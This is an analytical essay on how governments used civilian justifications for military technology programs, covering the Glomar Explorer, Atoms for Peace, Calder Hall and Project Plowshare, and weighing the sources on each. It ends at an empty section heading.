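# Civilian benefit narratives and the building of military technology capacity

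## How a civilian purpose can serve a military one

Governments and companies have often defended technologies with military value by pointing to their civilian benefits. Since the 1950s the promised benefits have included canals dug with nuclear explosives, scientific satellites, vaccines and, most recently, cures found by AI. A *civilian justification* is the public claim that a program exists for its peaceful benefits, whether or not the claim is true.

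The Hughes Glomar Explorer is a simple example. In the summer of 1974 the ship worked in the Pacific northwest of Hawaii, supposedly mining manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed. Its crew was actually raising part of a Soviet submarine that had sunk in 1968 with three nuclear missiles aboard. According to *Project AZORIAN*, the CIA's own account of the operation, the billionaire Howard Hughes posed as the ship's owner, and Soviet vessels watched much of the work without learning its purpose. The cover story lasted until February 1975, when the Los Angeles Times linked Hughes and the CIA to the recovery.

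### Dual use and latent capacity

A *dual-use technology* has both civilian and military applications. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, and that even the most lethal weapons often have peaceful counterparts. Gene Keselman and Fiona Murray of MIT also note the term's breadth in *Dual-Use Is a Strategy, Not a Category (Nor a Trap)*, published by War on the Rocks in 2025. They write that it arose after the Second World War for a narrow set of nuclear materials that could be used in weapons or power stations, and now covers so many products that it has lost most of its meaning. They prefer to treat dual use as a company's strategy for choosing markets. For example, the robot maker iRobot began with military machines for bomb disposal and reconnaissance, then moved to household vacuum cleaners,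 while the weather company Tomorrow.io sold first to airlines and other businesses and later to the US Air Force.

That works for a firm that sells openly to both civilian and military customers, but it helps less when a government hides one of its purposes. An observer then needs to know how technologies differ, which Vaynman and Volpe set out to measure.

*Latent capacity* means the skills, materials and facilities that would let a state build a weapon quickly if it chose to. Most of the research concerns nuclear weapons, where scholars call it latency. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build a nuclear bomb between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of them went on to acquire an arsenal, so the capacity by itself is weak evidence that a state plans to build a weapon.

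Fuhrmann and Tkach report preliminary evidence that latent states, which could build a nuclear weapon but haven't, are less likely to become targets in militarized disputes. These states also differ from others in many other ways, which may explain the result. If the finding holds up, a government could gain some military advantage from a civilian nuclear industry without making a weapon, and without anyone having lied about what the reactors were for.

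No threshold has been settled for how quickly a state must be able to build a nuclear weapon to count as having latent capacity. At a workshop summarized by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, some participants wanted a precise definition of latency and others preferred a loose one. One warned that tying latency to civil nuclear power could look like opposition to nuclear power as such. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan asks whether disarmed states could rearm in five days, five weeks, five months or five years. He complains that political scientists have often neglected the technical details of the nuclear fuel cycle on which the answer depends. Latent capacity is therefore a matter of degree, naturally measured by the time a state would need to build a weapon.

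### Six relations between stated and actual purpose

A program's public purpose and its actual purpose can stand in several relations, and the word "cover" fits only one of them well.

- A *cover story* is a civilian purpose invented to hide a military one, with little or no civilian work behind it. The Glomar Explorer's mining voyage of 1974 is a clean case.
- A *double-purpose program* has real civilian output, while its sponsors conceal or play down a military purpose. Atoms for Peace, the American campaign of the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology, helped other countries acquire research reactors and also, as Barletta (2001), in *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, argues, drew attention away from a huge American weapons buildup.
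- A *shared label* is a peaceful description that lets people with opposed aims work on the same technology. In India and three other countries, Barletta finds, both advocates and opponents of atomic weapons could support a "peaceful nuclear explosion" (PNE), a nuclear explosion said to serve engineering, mining or science.
- *Later conversion* happens when someone puts the results of a sincere civilian program to military use afterwards. Commercial competition made small unarmed drones cheap and easy to use, which, on Vaynman and Volpe's account, helped to spread drones through a wide range of military missions.
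- *Declared dual use* means that the sponsors state both purposes openly, as the White House did in 1996 for the satellite navigation system GPS.
- A *reverse justification* is a military reason given for work whose benefits are largely civilian or commercial. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, supporters of an American education bill presented it as a defense measure.

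With the education bill, sponsors did the reverse and used a military purpose to advance a civilian one. STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* (2021) notes that federal aid to education had met strong resistance in the US Senate for decades. On the day Sputnik first orbited, Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, sent a memo to his chairman, Lister Hill. According to the U.S. Senate's *Stewart E. McClure*, he suggested that a pending education bill might stand a better chance if its backers presented it as a defense measure. Hill and his coauthor in the House, Carl Elliott, renamed the bill, and the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958) opens with the aim "to strengthen the national defense". Sponsors emphasize the purpose their audience will fund, which in the autumn of 1957 was the military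 one.

The relation between a program's civilian and military purposes can also change over time. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) described GPS as "designed as a dual-use system" whose primary purpose was to make US and allied forces more effective, and promised the civilian signal worldwide, free of direct user fees. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* describes the system as originally solely military, and Weeden (2025) traces its wider civil and commercial use to decisions under Presidents Reagan, Clinton and George W. Bush. If the magazine is right, the White House's wording fits the GPS of 1996 better than the original design. The date of an official history therefore matters, because sponsors of dual-use programs tend to describe a program's origin in terms that suit the present.

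### Intention, effect and capacity

People who argue about such programs often conflate three questions: what the founders intended, how the justification affected the program, and what capacity existed at the end.

A civilian justification can bring a program money, recruits who would not knowingly work on a weapon, public consent, equipment and training from abroad, and exemption from treaties. Barletta gives nuclear examples of several of these benefits. The physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory won generous government funding for peaceful nuclear explosives, and the negotiators of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) included a provision for such explosives.

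None of this establishes what the founders wanted or what they ended up with, and Australia, another of Barletta's cases, shows that the two can differ widely. In 1962 American and Australian officials began to discuss using nuclear explosives to blast a harbor out of the coast at Cape Keraudren, in the northwest. One plan called for five devices of 200 kilotons each. An Australian technical mission visited the United States in 1963 and concluded that nuclear explosives might play a "significant, if limited, role" in construction and mining, which seems to be a sincere engineering judgment. Yet in 1969 the head of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission in effect described a latent capacity when he said that nuclear explosives would give a future government that wanted weapons a basis from which it "could move with the minimum delay to provide such means of defence".

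So the intentions were mixed, but the justification was still useful. It led to a joint evaluation program with the United States in January 1969, and it gave Australian officials a reason to hesitate over the NPT, which would have barred them from developing their own explosives. But it produced almost no capacity. Officials halted the harbor project in March 1969 because they could not justify it financially, and the treaty took effect for Australia in January 1973. A historian could misread these intentions by relying only on the 1969 remark, which might suggest a bomb program, or only on the outcome, which might suggest that nobody had considered a bomb.

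The Glomar Explorer, by contrast, was built to gather intelligence on Soviet missiles and submarines, under a cover story about seabed mining. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* describes secrecy as perhaps the most complex problem of the whole operation, since the Soviets might have tried to protect the wreck had they known. But much of the lasting capacity was civilian. *To the Deep End or Out of Their Depth?* (Carboex, 2023) recounts press reports from autumn 1978 that a consortium including Lockheed, Amoco, Shell and the Dutch firm Boskalis had leased the ship from the US government to test the mining of nodules.

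### What the word "cover" leaves open

A secret document in which officials call a civilian purpose a "cover" is good evidence about the people who wrote it and those who shared their knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else in the program, and weaker still about the civilian idea itself.

Chuck Cannon, a young naval architect, worked on the Glomar Explorer's hull with the chief engineer of the drilling company Global Marine. According to Milgrom's *Submerged* (2020), Cannon had heard that the ship would mine manganese for Howard Hughes, and he took an offer that "only an idiot would refuse". Ackerman's *The Trojan Seahorse* quotes a participant who learned the truth only once the ship was complete: "I was dumbfounded." The sincerity of such people helped the deception work. Honest testimony from engineers therefore cannot rule out a hidden purpose, and a planner's cynical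 memo cannot prove that the engineers knew of one.

The idea of deep-sea mining also predated the CIA's use of it. The historian Mats Ingulstad says in Norwegian SciTech News' *Strange bedfellows* that the agency latched on to something that already looked increasingly feasible. The copper producer Kennecott, which feared the nationalization of its assets in Chile, had been studying deep-sea mining for several years, and so had Reynolds Metals. According to Carboex, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, spoke to the General Assembly about the wealth of the nodules in 1967, a year before the submarine sank. The planners needed a story that competent people would believe, and mining was the best one available because such people were already considering it.

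Many sincere ventures in a new technology can be expected to disappoint, so the later failure of a civilian project does not show that its backers were insincere. The mining consortia of the 1970s had invested real money in nodules, but by the early 1980s, Carboex writes, legal uncertainty, falling metal prices and technical obstacles had ended the boom before anyone ran a full commercial operation.

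It may be impossible to identify one true purpose for a program with a shared label. Barletta uses the term "multivocality" for an action that different participants can each coherently understand in their own way. Some may want a weapon and others may want a harbor, and they do not need to resolve this difference as long as the work is the same.

### What makes a civilian justification believable

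Whether anyone can check a claim of civilian purpose depends heavily on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies along two dimensions, which they devised to explain why states can agree to limit some weapons but not others.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It has four attributes: the equipment's physical characteristics, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from civilian to military use. Vaynman and Volpe place warships near the easily distinguished end of the scale and biotechnology near the other. One example of biotechnology is the fermenter, a closed tank in which manufacturers grow microbes for vaccines, enzymes or food.

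| Attribute | Warship | Fermenter |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Size, shape and materials differ from those of a merchant ship | The tank looks the same whatever grows in it, and the organisms are microscopic |
| Development pathway | Designers and shipyards follow a distinct military design | Vaccine makers and weapons makers share much of the equipment and technique |
| Deployment pattern | Navies base and sail it in recognizable ways | It stands indoors, in a plant like many others |
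| Conversion speed | Turning a cargo ship into a capable warship takes long, visible work | A new culture can go into the same tank, though a lethal one needs safe handling |

Navies could once disguise a metal warship as a merchant vessel, but the changes degraded its performance. A fermenter for military use needs little disguise because it looks much like a civilian one.

*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, which is the cost of developing and deploying one more unit. Cheaper technologies spread more widely. Vaynman and Volpe score the military and civilian sides separately. Ships rank high on both. Many civilian industries use biotechnology, but biological weapons, where states have had them, belonged to specialized units with narrow missions. Nuclear technology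 is expensive and has few uses on either side, however important those uses are.

Low distinguishability makes a false civilian claim easy to maintain and a true one hard to prove, since the honest owner of a fermenter can show a visitor little that a dishonest owner could not. Wide integration means that a technology has many civilian users, so almost any purchase of equipment has a plausible innocent explanation. It also gives owners legitimate reasons to turn inspectors away, which makes a refusal poor evidence of guilt. In Vaynman and Volpe's example, a visit to a civilian drone factory could expose the design of valuable commercial power systems or reveal how many military drones the country could build in a war.

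Builders can also deliberately make a military project harder to distinguish from a civilian one. The Glomar Explorer had a derrick, a long string of steel pipe and a well in the middle of the hull, all of which make sense on a mining ship. Its giant claw, made to grip a submarine, would have given the operation away, so contractors assembled it under a roof and loaded it into the ship from below, off a submerged barge. The Soviet crews who came to look saw a vessel that could have been mining, as its owner claimed.

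Applying the scheme to a fermenter takes it somewhat beyond its original scope, because Vaynman and Volpe scored only technologies that can serve as weapons or weapons platforms. They left out components, communications equipment and means of production, most of which they expect to be both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. That group includes factories, microprocessors and manufacturing techniques, whose civilian justifications would be the hardest for an outsider to check.

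## Atoms for Peace and the Calder Hall reactors

A single nuclear reactor can make both electricity and plutonium for bombs. In the 1950s the American and British governments each presented reactors to the public as peaceful while building up their nuclear arsenals.

### What Eisenhower offered

President Dwight D. Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He spoke first about weapons, telling the delegates that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*, 1953). He then proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to medicine, agriculture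 and electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world".

Eisenhower was open about wanting to change opinion. He hoped to "hasten the day when fear of the atom will begin to disappear", and to show all peoples that the great powers put human aspirations before armaments. He also expected the contributions to start reducing the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, though he admitted the first ones would be small.

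While diplomats negotiated over the agency, the United States started a narrower interim program for friendly countries. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955), a draft for the body that coordinated Eisenhower's national security policy across departments, lists the help on offer. A reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, would take up to 20 foreign students for a first course of about seven months. Other visitors could learn to handle radioisotopes, the radioactive materials used in medicine and research, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Friendly governments could ask for technical libraries of about 10,000 reports each, and for help with the design and fuel of research reactors, which are used for experiments and training and don't generate power for sale.

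Recipients were to pay most of the direct costs, including $100,000 to several million dollars to build a reactor. The United States later added a subsidy of $350,000 for each research reactor. Barletta notes that it signed 22 bilateral agreements on nuclear cooperation between 1954 and 1958. So the civilian program was real, though it was far from supplying electricity to the parts of the world that were short of power.

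### What officials wanted from it

Officials were thinking about foreign opinion well before Eisenhower's speech. The CIA's *Political and Psychological Effects of a US Program for Cooperation*, a secret memorandum on sharing peaceful atomic technology, dates from 1951, more than two years earlier. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* goes back further, to the radioisotopes that the United States sent to friendly nations in the late 1940s. He finds that scientists as well as policymakers valued peaceful uses of the atom as a way to win "hearts and minds".

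By January 1955 the staff of the Operations Coordinating Board planned to release stories about peaceful uses of atomic energy just before and just after the dates when weapons would dominate the headlines, so as to "reduce attention to nuclear weapons news". A calendar for the year listed diplomatic meetings, weapons events and peaceful events in parallel columns. In the first quarter, press stories from the Nevada Test Site appear alongside the opening ceremonies of the Argonne reactor school. This draft is not evidence of what newspapers printed, but it strongly suggests that the staff intended to use the civilian program as a distraction.

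Ten months later Stefan Possony, an Air Force intelligence specialist, judged that the program was having this effect. He wrote one of a set of secret papers for a panel that advised Nelson Rockefeller, Eisenhower's special assistant. Possony (1955), in *Psychological Aspects of United States Strategy*, credited Atoms for Peace with drawing popular attention away from "the image of a United States bent on nuclear holocaust". He expected the better climate of opinion to help other American ventures, "including defense measures". According to the panel's covering letter, the individual papers were not part of its agreed report, so this was Possony's opinion and not a government finding.

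Possony also believed in nuclear power, and most of his paper is an economic case for it. He expected world electricity production to grow at least three or four times by 2000, doubted that coal could keep up, and put the cost of nuclear electricity at about that of electricity from coal. He hoped that electrification abroad would create a huge market for American generators and appliances. Yet in a passage that Barletta quotes, he conceded that without the "psychological pressures" there was "really no great urgency about nuclear power as such", because conventional fuels would be enough for many years. He seems to have thought that the technology was worth having eventually, but that the reason to hurry was political.

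The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to about 18,700 in 1960, despite hopes that Atoms for Peace would reduce stockpiles. According to Barletta, the United States could make 140 weapons a year when Eisenhower took office and more than 7,000 a year by the end of his second term.

It is less clear that Atoms for Peace made the buildup possible. American strategy at the time rested on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, and Eisenhower might well have won funding for the buildup without any peaceful program. But Barletta writes that Atoms for Peace was key in persuading Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 so that the United States could provide nuclear weapons to its NATO allies. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, later also tried to improve the atom's image with Project Plowshare, its program of peaceful nuclear explosions.

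### Did the program slow the spread of weapons?

Defenders of Atoms for Peace reply that it also created the system that now restrains the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency Eisenhower proposed was founded in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency. It runs *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Barletta acknowledges the argument that without the program's norms and institutions, nuclear technology might have spread even more widely and under less control.

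The argument depends on what would have happened otherwise. American officials believed that the Soviet Union and Western Europe would get around American secrecy anyway, and that the United States could therefore slow and channel the spread of the technology but not stop it. If they were right, the alternative to American reactors with conditions attached was reactors from another supplier, perhaps with no conditions.

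Possony's paper is some evidence that the concern with inspection was sincere, because it was secret and so was not written to reassure the public. He warned that someone could divert exported material for "military, revolutionary, or even criminal purposes". He wanted a system of accounting and inspection, and suggested that it would best serve American interests if all the reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, were in the United States. He also hoped that once governments were used to inspectors in their power stations, they would accept arms control more easily.

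On the other hand, the program also spread nuclear knowledge quickly. Eisenhower had recommended his plan partly because it could start without an agreed system of worldwide inspection. At an international conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists released information about almost every stage of the civil nuclear fuel cycle except uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the easily split form of uranium. American training and subsidies also created agencies and interest groups in some two dozen countries that wanted their own nuclear programs, and India later used a foreign-supplied reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. Barletta calls the spread of sensitive technology indisputable, whereas the restraining effect has to be inferred by estimating what would have happened without the program. The program could plausibly have spread the technology for making weapons while also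 making its use easier to detect.

### One reactor, two products

Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall in Cumberland, had a military purpose from the start. Britain decided in 1947 to build atomic weapons and chose plutonium over uranium for the bomb because it could not yet enrich uranium. Taylor (2016), in *August 27, 1956*, traces Calder Hall to this need for plutonium. Two air-cooled reactors at neighboring Windscale were already making plutonium, but they wasted their heat. Engineers called the Calder Hall design PIPPA, for "pressurized pile producing industrial power and plutonium".

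The Calder Hall reactors produced electricity and plutonium from the same fuel, natural uranium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, whose atoms split when they absorb a neutron, releasing heat and more neutrons. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. When a uranium-238 atom absorbs one of these neutrons, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which can power a bomb. Blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons so that the reaction could run on natural uranium, and carbon dioxide gas carried the heat away to make steam for the turbines. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Decommissioning the world's first commercial nuclear power station* still describes this type of reactor, known as Magnox, as a "power/production reactor".

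The operator's main choice is how long to leave the fuel in the reactor. Over time, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, which can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and make the explosion much weaker. Weapon designers therefore prefer plutonium with less than about 7 percent plutonium-240, and an operator who wants to produce it removes the fuel after months instead of years.

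An outside observer could not tell from Calder Hall's building, turbines and steam whether electricity or plutonium mattered more. The refueling records would be much better evidence. Short fuel cycles are expensive for a power company because each ton of uranium yields less electricity and more fuel has to be made and reprocessed. In its early years Calder Hall went through about two loads of fuel a year, a rate that suited plutonium production far better than power generation.

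### What the British public was told

The first public statements did not mention weapons. In January 1953 the Minister of Supply, Duncan Sandys, told the House of Commons that the planned type of reactor would generate electricity and yield plutonium as a by-product "which could be used as fuel for further reactors" (Hansard, 1953). In April he announced an "experimental atomic power station" at Calder Hall, but less than three weeks later he declined to estimate its capacity, cost or completion date (Hansard, 1953).

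Ministers became much franker in 1955, when the government ordered six more reactors of the same design. Asked why they were outside the published civil program, the minister Nigel Birch said the Atomic Energy Authority was building them "to provide additional fissile material for military purposes as well as electricity" (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Authority*). In November another minister, Lancelot Joynson-Hicks, called the six "exact copies of the Calder Hall Reactor" and said that, unlike the civil stations, they were not "primarily for the production of electricity" (Hansard, 1955).

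Three days earlier, the trade journal The Engineer had already described the station as generating electricity "as a by-product in the production of plutonium", in an article that Ford reprints in *November 1955*. Sandys had put electricity first and plutonium second.

The speakers at the opening ceremony on 17 October 1956 said none of this and did not mention plutonium (The London Gazette, 1956). R. A. Butler, the Lord Privy Seal, spoke of electricity for homes and factories and of Britain's shortage of coal and oil. Sir Edwin Plowden, chairman of the Atomic Energy Authority, spoke of the birth of a new industry. Queen Elizabeth II did mention the atomic bomb in her reply, but she presented it as part of the past. She said that a power that had been "such a terrifying weapon of destruction" now served the common good.

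Yet in a book on the station published the same year, Kenneth Jay wrote that its designers meant it "to produce plutonium for military purposes as well as electric power" (quoted in Lowry, 2016, *Letter sent to the Daily Mail*). Jay added that the civil program depended to some extent on the military one.

Calder Hall therefore had two purposes, and the military one was poorly concealed. Anyone who followed Parliament or the engineering press could learn about the plutonium, while someone who knew only the ceremony would have thought that Britain had turned from bombs to electricity. The electricity was also a real benefit. Engineers designed the station to last 20 years, and it supplied the grid for 47, until 2003.

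In June 1958 the Ministry of Defence announced modifications to some of the civil power stations as well, so that their plutonium could serve military purposes if needed. In a parliamentary debate, one member objected in principle and thought it "not entirely respectable" that the ministry had made the announcement (Hansard, 1958). Three days after that debate, a minister called the change an insurance in case the eight reactors at Calder Hall and its sister station, Chapelcross, did not make enough plutonium (Hansard, 1958). The government was thus openly adding latent military capacity to civilian plants. Lowry goes further and states that the civil station at Hinkley Point also operated for military production. The modifications alone cannot establish that, since the government could have made them without ever using the plutonium for military purposes.

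Calder Hall ran mainly on commercial fuel cycles from 1964, and in April 1995 the British government announced that it had stopped producing plutonium for weapons. It is harder to establish how much of the station's plutonium went into warheads. *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, a Ministry of Defence account, traces plutonium into and out of the factory that made the warhead components. It was compiled without examining the records of what each reactor discharged, and nobody had been required to keep consolidated records that would make the plutonium easy to trace.

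### Civil reactors and military skills today

More recent arguments about the military value of Britain's civil nuclear industry concern its workforce rather than plutonium. In 2016, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, with Emily Cox, asked why British governments remained so attached to new nuclear power stations when other low-carbon sources were getting cheaper. They pointed to the Royal Navy's nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactors need specialist engineers, welders, regulators and suppliers. A civil industry helps to train and employ them between naval orders. On this view, households pay for part of a military workforce through their electricity bills, and this cost doesn't appear in the defense budget.

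Governments have become quite open about the connection. In December 2020 President Emmanuel Macron said at the Le Creusot forge, which makes large reactor parts, that France's civil and military nuclear industries could not exist without each other. In its civil nuclear roadmap of January 2024, the British government promised to look for ways to align civil and defense nuclear work. The present arrangement is therefore closer to declared dual use than Calder Hall was when it opened.

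But shared skills do not show why a government builds reactors. Any country with both industries would want them to share welders and training colleges, whatever its reasons for having each. South Korea has built a large fleet of power reactors without nuclear weapons or nuclear submarines, and the reasons British ministers have given are chiefly lower carbon emissions and secure energy supplies. Stirling and Johnstone can answer that those reasons don't explain the choice of nuclear power over cheaper alternatives, but whether the alternatives are cheaper depends on how one prices the backup that wind and solar power need. Better evidence would be a cabinet paper or budget decision in which ministers chose a reactor over a cheaper source of electricity to keep the submarine workforce employed.

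## Peaceful nuclear explosions in the United States and the Soviet Union

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. Over the next two decades, its scientists proposed using them to dig harbors and canals, cut a highway through mountains in California, and shatter the rock around deposits of natural gas. They carried out 27 tests, but none led to a harbor, a canal or gas that could be sold.

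### The idea and the test moratorium

The idea of peaceful nuclear explosions came out of the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt closed the canal, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California calculated that 520 nuclear explosions could cut a substitute canal through Israel's Negev desert, according to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024). Nobody pursued that plan, but the laboratory held a symposium on peaceful nuclear explosives in February 1957, and the Atomic Energy Commission approved the Plowshare program in June.

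That September the radioactivity from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton underground weapons test, stayed inside a Nevada mesa. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, writes that Rainier gave the Plowshare scientists new confidence, because until then they had only theories about how a nuclear explosion would affect the surrounding rock.

The AEC publicly announced Plowshare in June 1958. Five months later the United States and the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests while they negotiated a permanent ban, and the moratorium lasted until September 1961. Edward Teller had become Livermore's director in April 1958, so for most of his two years in charge his staff could not test the devices they designed. Planning for Plowshare gave some of them work, including members of the group that ran the laboratory's weapons tests.

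Their most advanced plan was Project Chariot, a harbor at Cape Thompson on the northwest coast of Alaska. Teller toured the state to promote it and told an Anchorage newspaper, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card." The original design had a total yield of 2,400 kilotons. A later version needed one explosive of 200 kilotons and four of 20 kilotons each.

The Inupiat village of Point Hope was only about 48 kilometers from the site. Local people pointed out that the harbor would be frozen for nine months of the year, and that the coal it was supposed to export lay far away. Biologists paid by the AEC to survey the area found that lichen was already absorbing fallout from earlier tests around the world. The villagers ate caribou that fed on this lichen. The AEC shelved Chariot in 1962, after spending about $27 million by Barletta's figures. Pell (2023), in *"Peaceful"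 nuclear explosives?*, notes that the agency never formally canceled the project.

### Craters, a canal and natural gas

The first Plowshare explosion, Gnome, took place in a salt bed in New Mexico in December 1961. The AEC invited reporters and foreign guests to watch an experiment in recovering heat and useful isotopes from an underground blast. Radioactive steam escaped through the access tunnel within minutes, and officials had to wash down cars before they let people leave.

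To dig a crater, engineers bury the explosive deep enough to trap most of the radioactivity but shallow enough for the blast to throw out the soil above. American engineers tried this on a large scale in Nevada in July 1962 with Sedan, a 104-kiloton explosion about 194 meters underground. It left a crater about 100 meters deep and 390 meters wide. It also spread detectable fallout as far as Illinois, and radioactive iodine turned up in milk in Utah.

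The most ambitious plan for such craters was a sea-level canal to replace the Panama Canal. Studies in 1960 considered five routes, requiring between 185 and 925 explosives. In 1964 Congress authorized $17.5 million for a fuller study that covered both nuclear and conventional digging. Plowshare scientists predicted where the fallout would go and estimated that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. Pell doubts that anyone could make such predictions reliably, because debris from Palanquin, a small cratering test in 1965, was more radioactive than predicted and drifted almost to Canada. In 1970 the canal commission advised the government not to base any decision on nuclear excavation becoming available.

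By then the program had turned to natural gas. Some gas sits in rock so dense that it barely flows toward a well. A deep nuclear explosion creates a cavity, the roof falls in to form a tall chimney of broken rock, and cracks spread outward and let the gas through. The AEC and private companies tried this three times:

| Test | Date and place | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy | December 1967, New Mexico | 29 kilotons | More gas flowed, but it contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen |
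| Rulison | September 1969, Colorado | 40 kilotons | One month's flow equaled about six years of the region's usual production, again with tritium |
| Rio Blanco | May 1973, Colorado | Three explosives of 33 kilotons | The three cavities failed to connect, and the gas contained radioactive strontium |

Tritium takes the place of ordinary hydrogen in the gas, so the companies could not filter it out. They never sold any of it.

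Sources differ on Plowshare's size, cost and end date. Pell counts 35 explosives in 27 tests, while Nordyke's breakdown adds up to 28 tests. Barletta puts the cost at more than $770 million, and Distillations at $700 million. Most histories say that Plowshare ended in 1977, but the Nevada National Security Site's official fact sheet gives the end of fiscal year 1975, and the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* gives 1975. The last explosion was in May 1973, and Nordyke describes a rapid rundown after the end of 1974, so 1975 may mark the end of most of the work and 1977 the formal closure.

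By Nordyke's count, only 12 of the 28 tests were field experiments with craters, gas or the effects of explosions in different kinds of rock. The other 16 were for device development, including nine to develop a "clean" explosive for digging.

### "Clean" bombs

A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb uses a fission explosion, which splits heavy atoms, to set off a fusion explosion, which joins light ones. Most of the long-lasting radioactivity comes from fission, so a bomb that gets more of its energy from fusion produces less fallout for the same yield, though some fission is always needed as a trigger.

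In 1957 Teller told Eisenhower that partly clean weapons already existed, and that with continued testing the laboratories could make entirely clean ones in six or seven years. In 1963 he told an audience that explosives clean enough for his purpose were still a few years away. Barletta treats the clean bomb mainly as an argument against a test ban, and an effective one, since developing such a bomb required more tests.

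Nordyke gives a more favorable account of the engineering. The nine tests, held between 1963 and 1970, led to a digging explosive that would release less fission debris into the air than a fission bomb with a yield of only 20 tons. This was a substantial improvement, though less than Teller had promised. Teller and his colleagues had also recommended clean bombs for the battlefield, but the armed forces showed little interest.

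Officials liked the idea of a clean bomb partly for its effect on opinion. A *Draft Presidential Statement* in Foreign Relations of the United States, written for a planned public test at Eniwetok in the Pacific, called such advances "forward steps toward protecting civilian non-combatants". Officials were presenting the clean bomb as a more humane weapon, apart from any use in digging canals.

### What the promoters wanted

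Participants have said that Plowshare had two military aims: to keep nuclear tests going despite a ban, and to make the public more comfortable with nuclear weapons. These aims need separate evidence because a laboratory that only wanted to keep testing could have done so underground and in secret, whereas changing public opinion required publicity.

The evidence for the aim of keeping tests going is much stronger. Teller openly opposed a test ban, and during the moratorium he argued that any treaty should exempt peaceful explosions. He directed the laboratory that ran Plowshare, so he was as close to the decisions as anyone, and he made these arguments at the time. But his lobbying shows only that he wanted to test, and he could also have believed in the harbor projects.

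Eisenhower's science advisers, who were independent of Livermore, warned him at the time that Plowshare could damage the test-ban talks. They did so in a confidential presentation, which Christian Herter sent to the AEC's chairman with *Letter From Herter to McCone*. They accepted the physics but said that no one had made a realistic estimate of the economics, and they saw no economic or scientific reason for haste. They also expected "inevitably widespread doubt concerning U.S. motives". They did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but their doubts make it harder to explain the promoters' hurry by the civilian benefits alone.

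Barletta also quotes a secret history of the period by William Ogle, a Los Alamos scientist who had helped run American tests. According to the Nevada Site Office's *Historical Publications*, Ogle's history is the only detailed insider account of American nuclear testing. Ogle described the Livermore staff as "fighting desperately for future nuclear device testing", under Plowshare or in any other way they could find. He also thought it would be "very simple to conduct weapons tests under the guise of Plowshare", and that people in the field considered it improper to admit this.

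Ogle wrote more than 20 years after the moratorium began, and Los Alamos was Livermore's rival. But he was writing for colleagues with security clearances, not for the public, and he was more sympathetic to Plowshare than his own director, Norris Bradbury, who had little interest in the program and thought a moratorium might benefit the country. The contrast between the laboratories suggests that enthusiasm for Plowshare went along with a strong wish to keep testing. Ogle said that disguised tests were possible, but he did not say that Livermore had carried any out.

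Ernest Graves, an Army engineer, was more direct, saying in an oral history interview that there was "no question" that Livermore's civilian scientists conceived of Plowshare "as a means to assure testing". He had directed the Nuclear Cratering Group at Livermore in 1963, so he knew the scientists and the program firsthand. But he was describing other people's motives years later, and the interviewer had suggested the answer by asking whether Plowshare was partly a guise for military testing.

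The claim that Plowshare was meant to make the public comfortable with nuclear weapons rests largely on one recollection. Gilinsky (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, recalls a briefing that Livermore's director gave to young scientists in 1964. The director confided that the real reason for Plowshare was to accustom the public to nuclear explosives rather than to bring economic benefits. This would make it easier, he said, for a president to release nuclear weapons for battle in wartime. The director was senior enough to know, and he had little reason to invent a remark that went against the program's public case. But Gilinsky published the story 60 years after the event, and the director may have been giving his own view, or an argument that he expected defense scientists to like. The draft statement on clean bombs makes the story more plausible because it shows that officials had thought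 about how to make nuclear weapons look less terrible, though it does not mention Plowshare in that connection.

Plowshare probably did little to prevent a complete test ban, whatever its promoters intended. Barletta gives Teller much of the credit or blame for the failure to reach one, but Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute it mainly to a dispute over inspections on Soviet territory, which would have been just as difficult without Plowshare. The AEC also did not use the program to get around the moratorium, since it set off no Plowshare explosions until after it ended.

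### The case for sincerity

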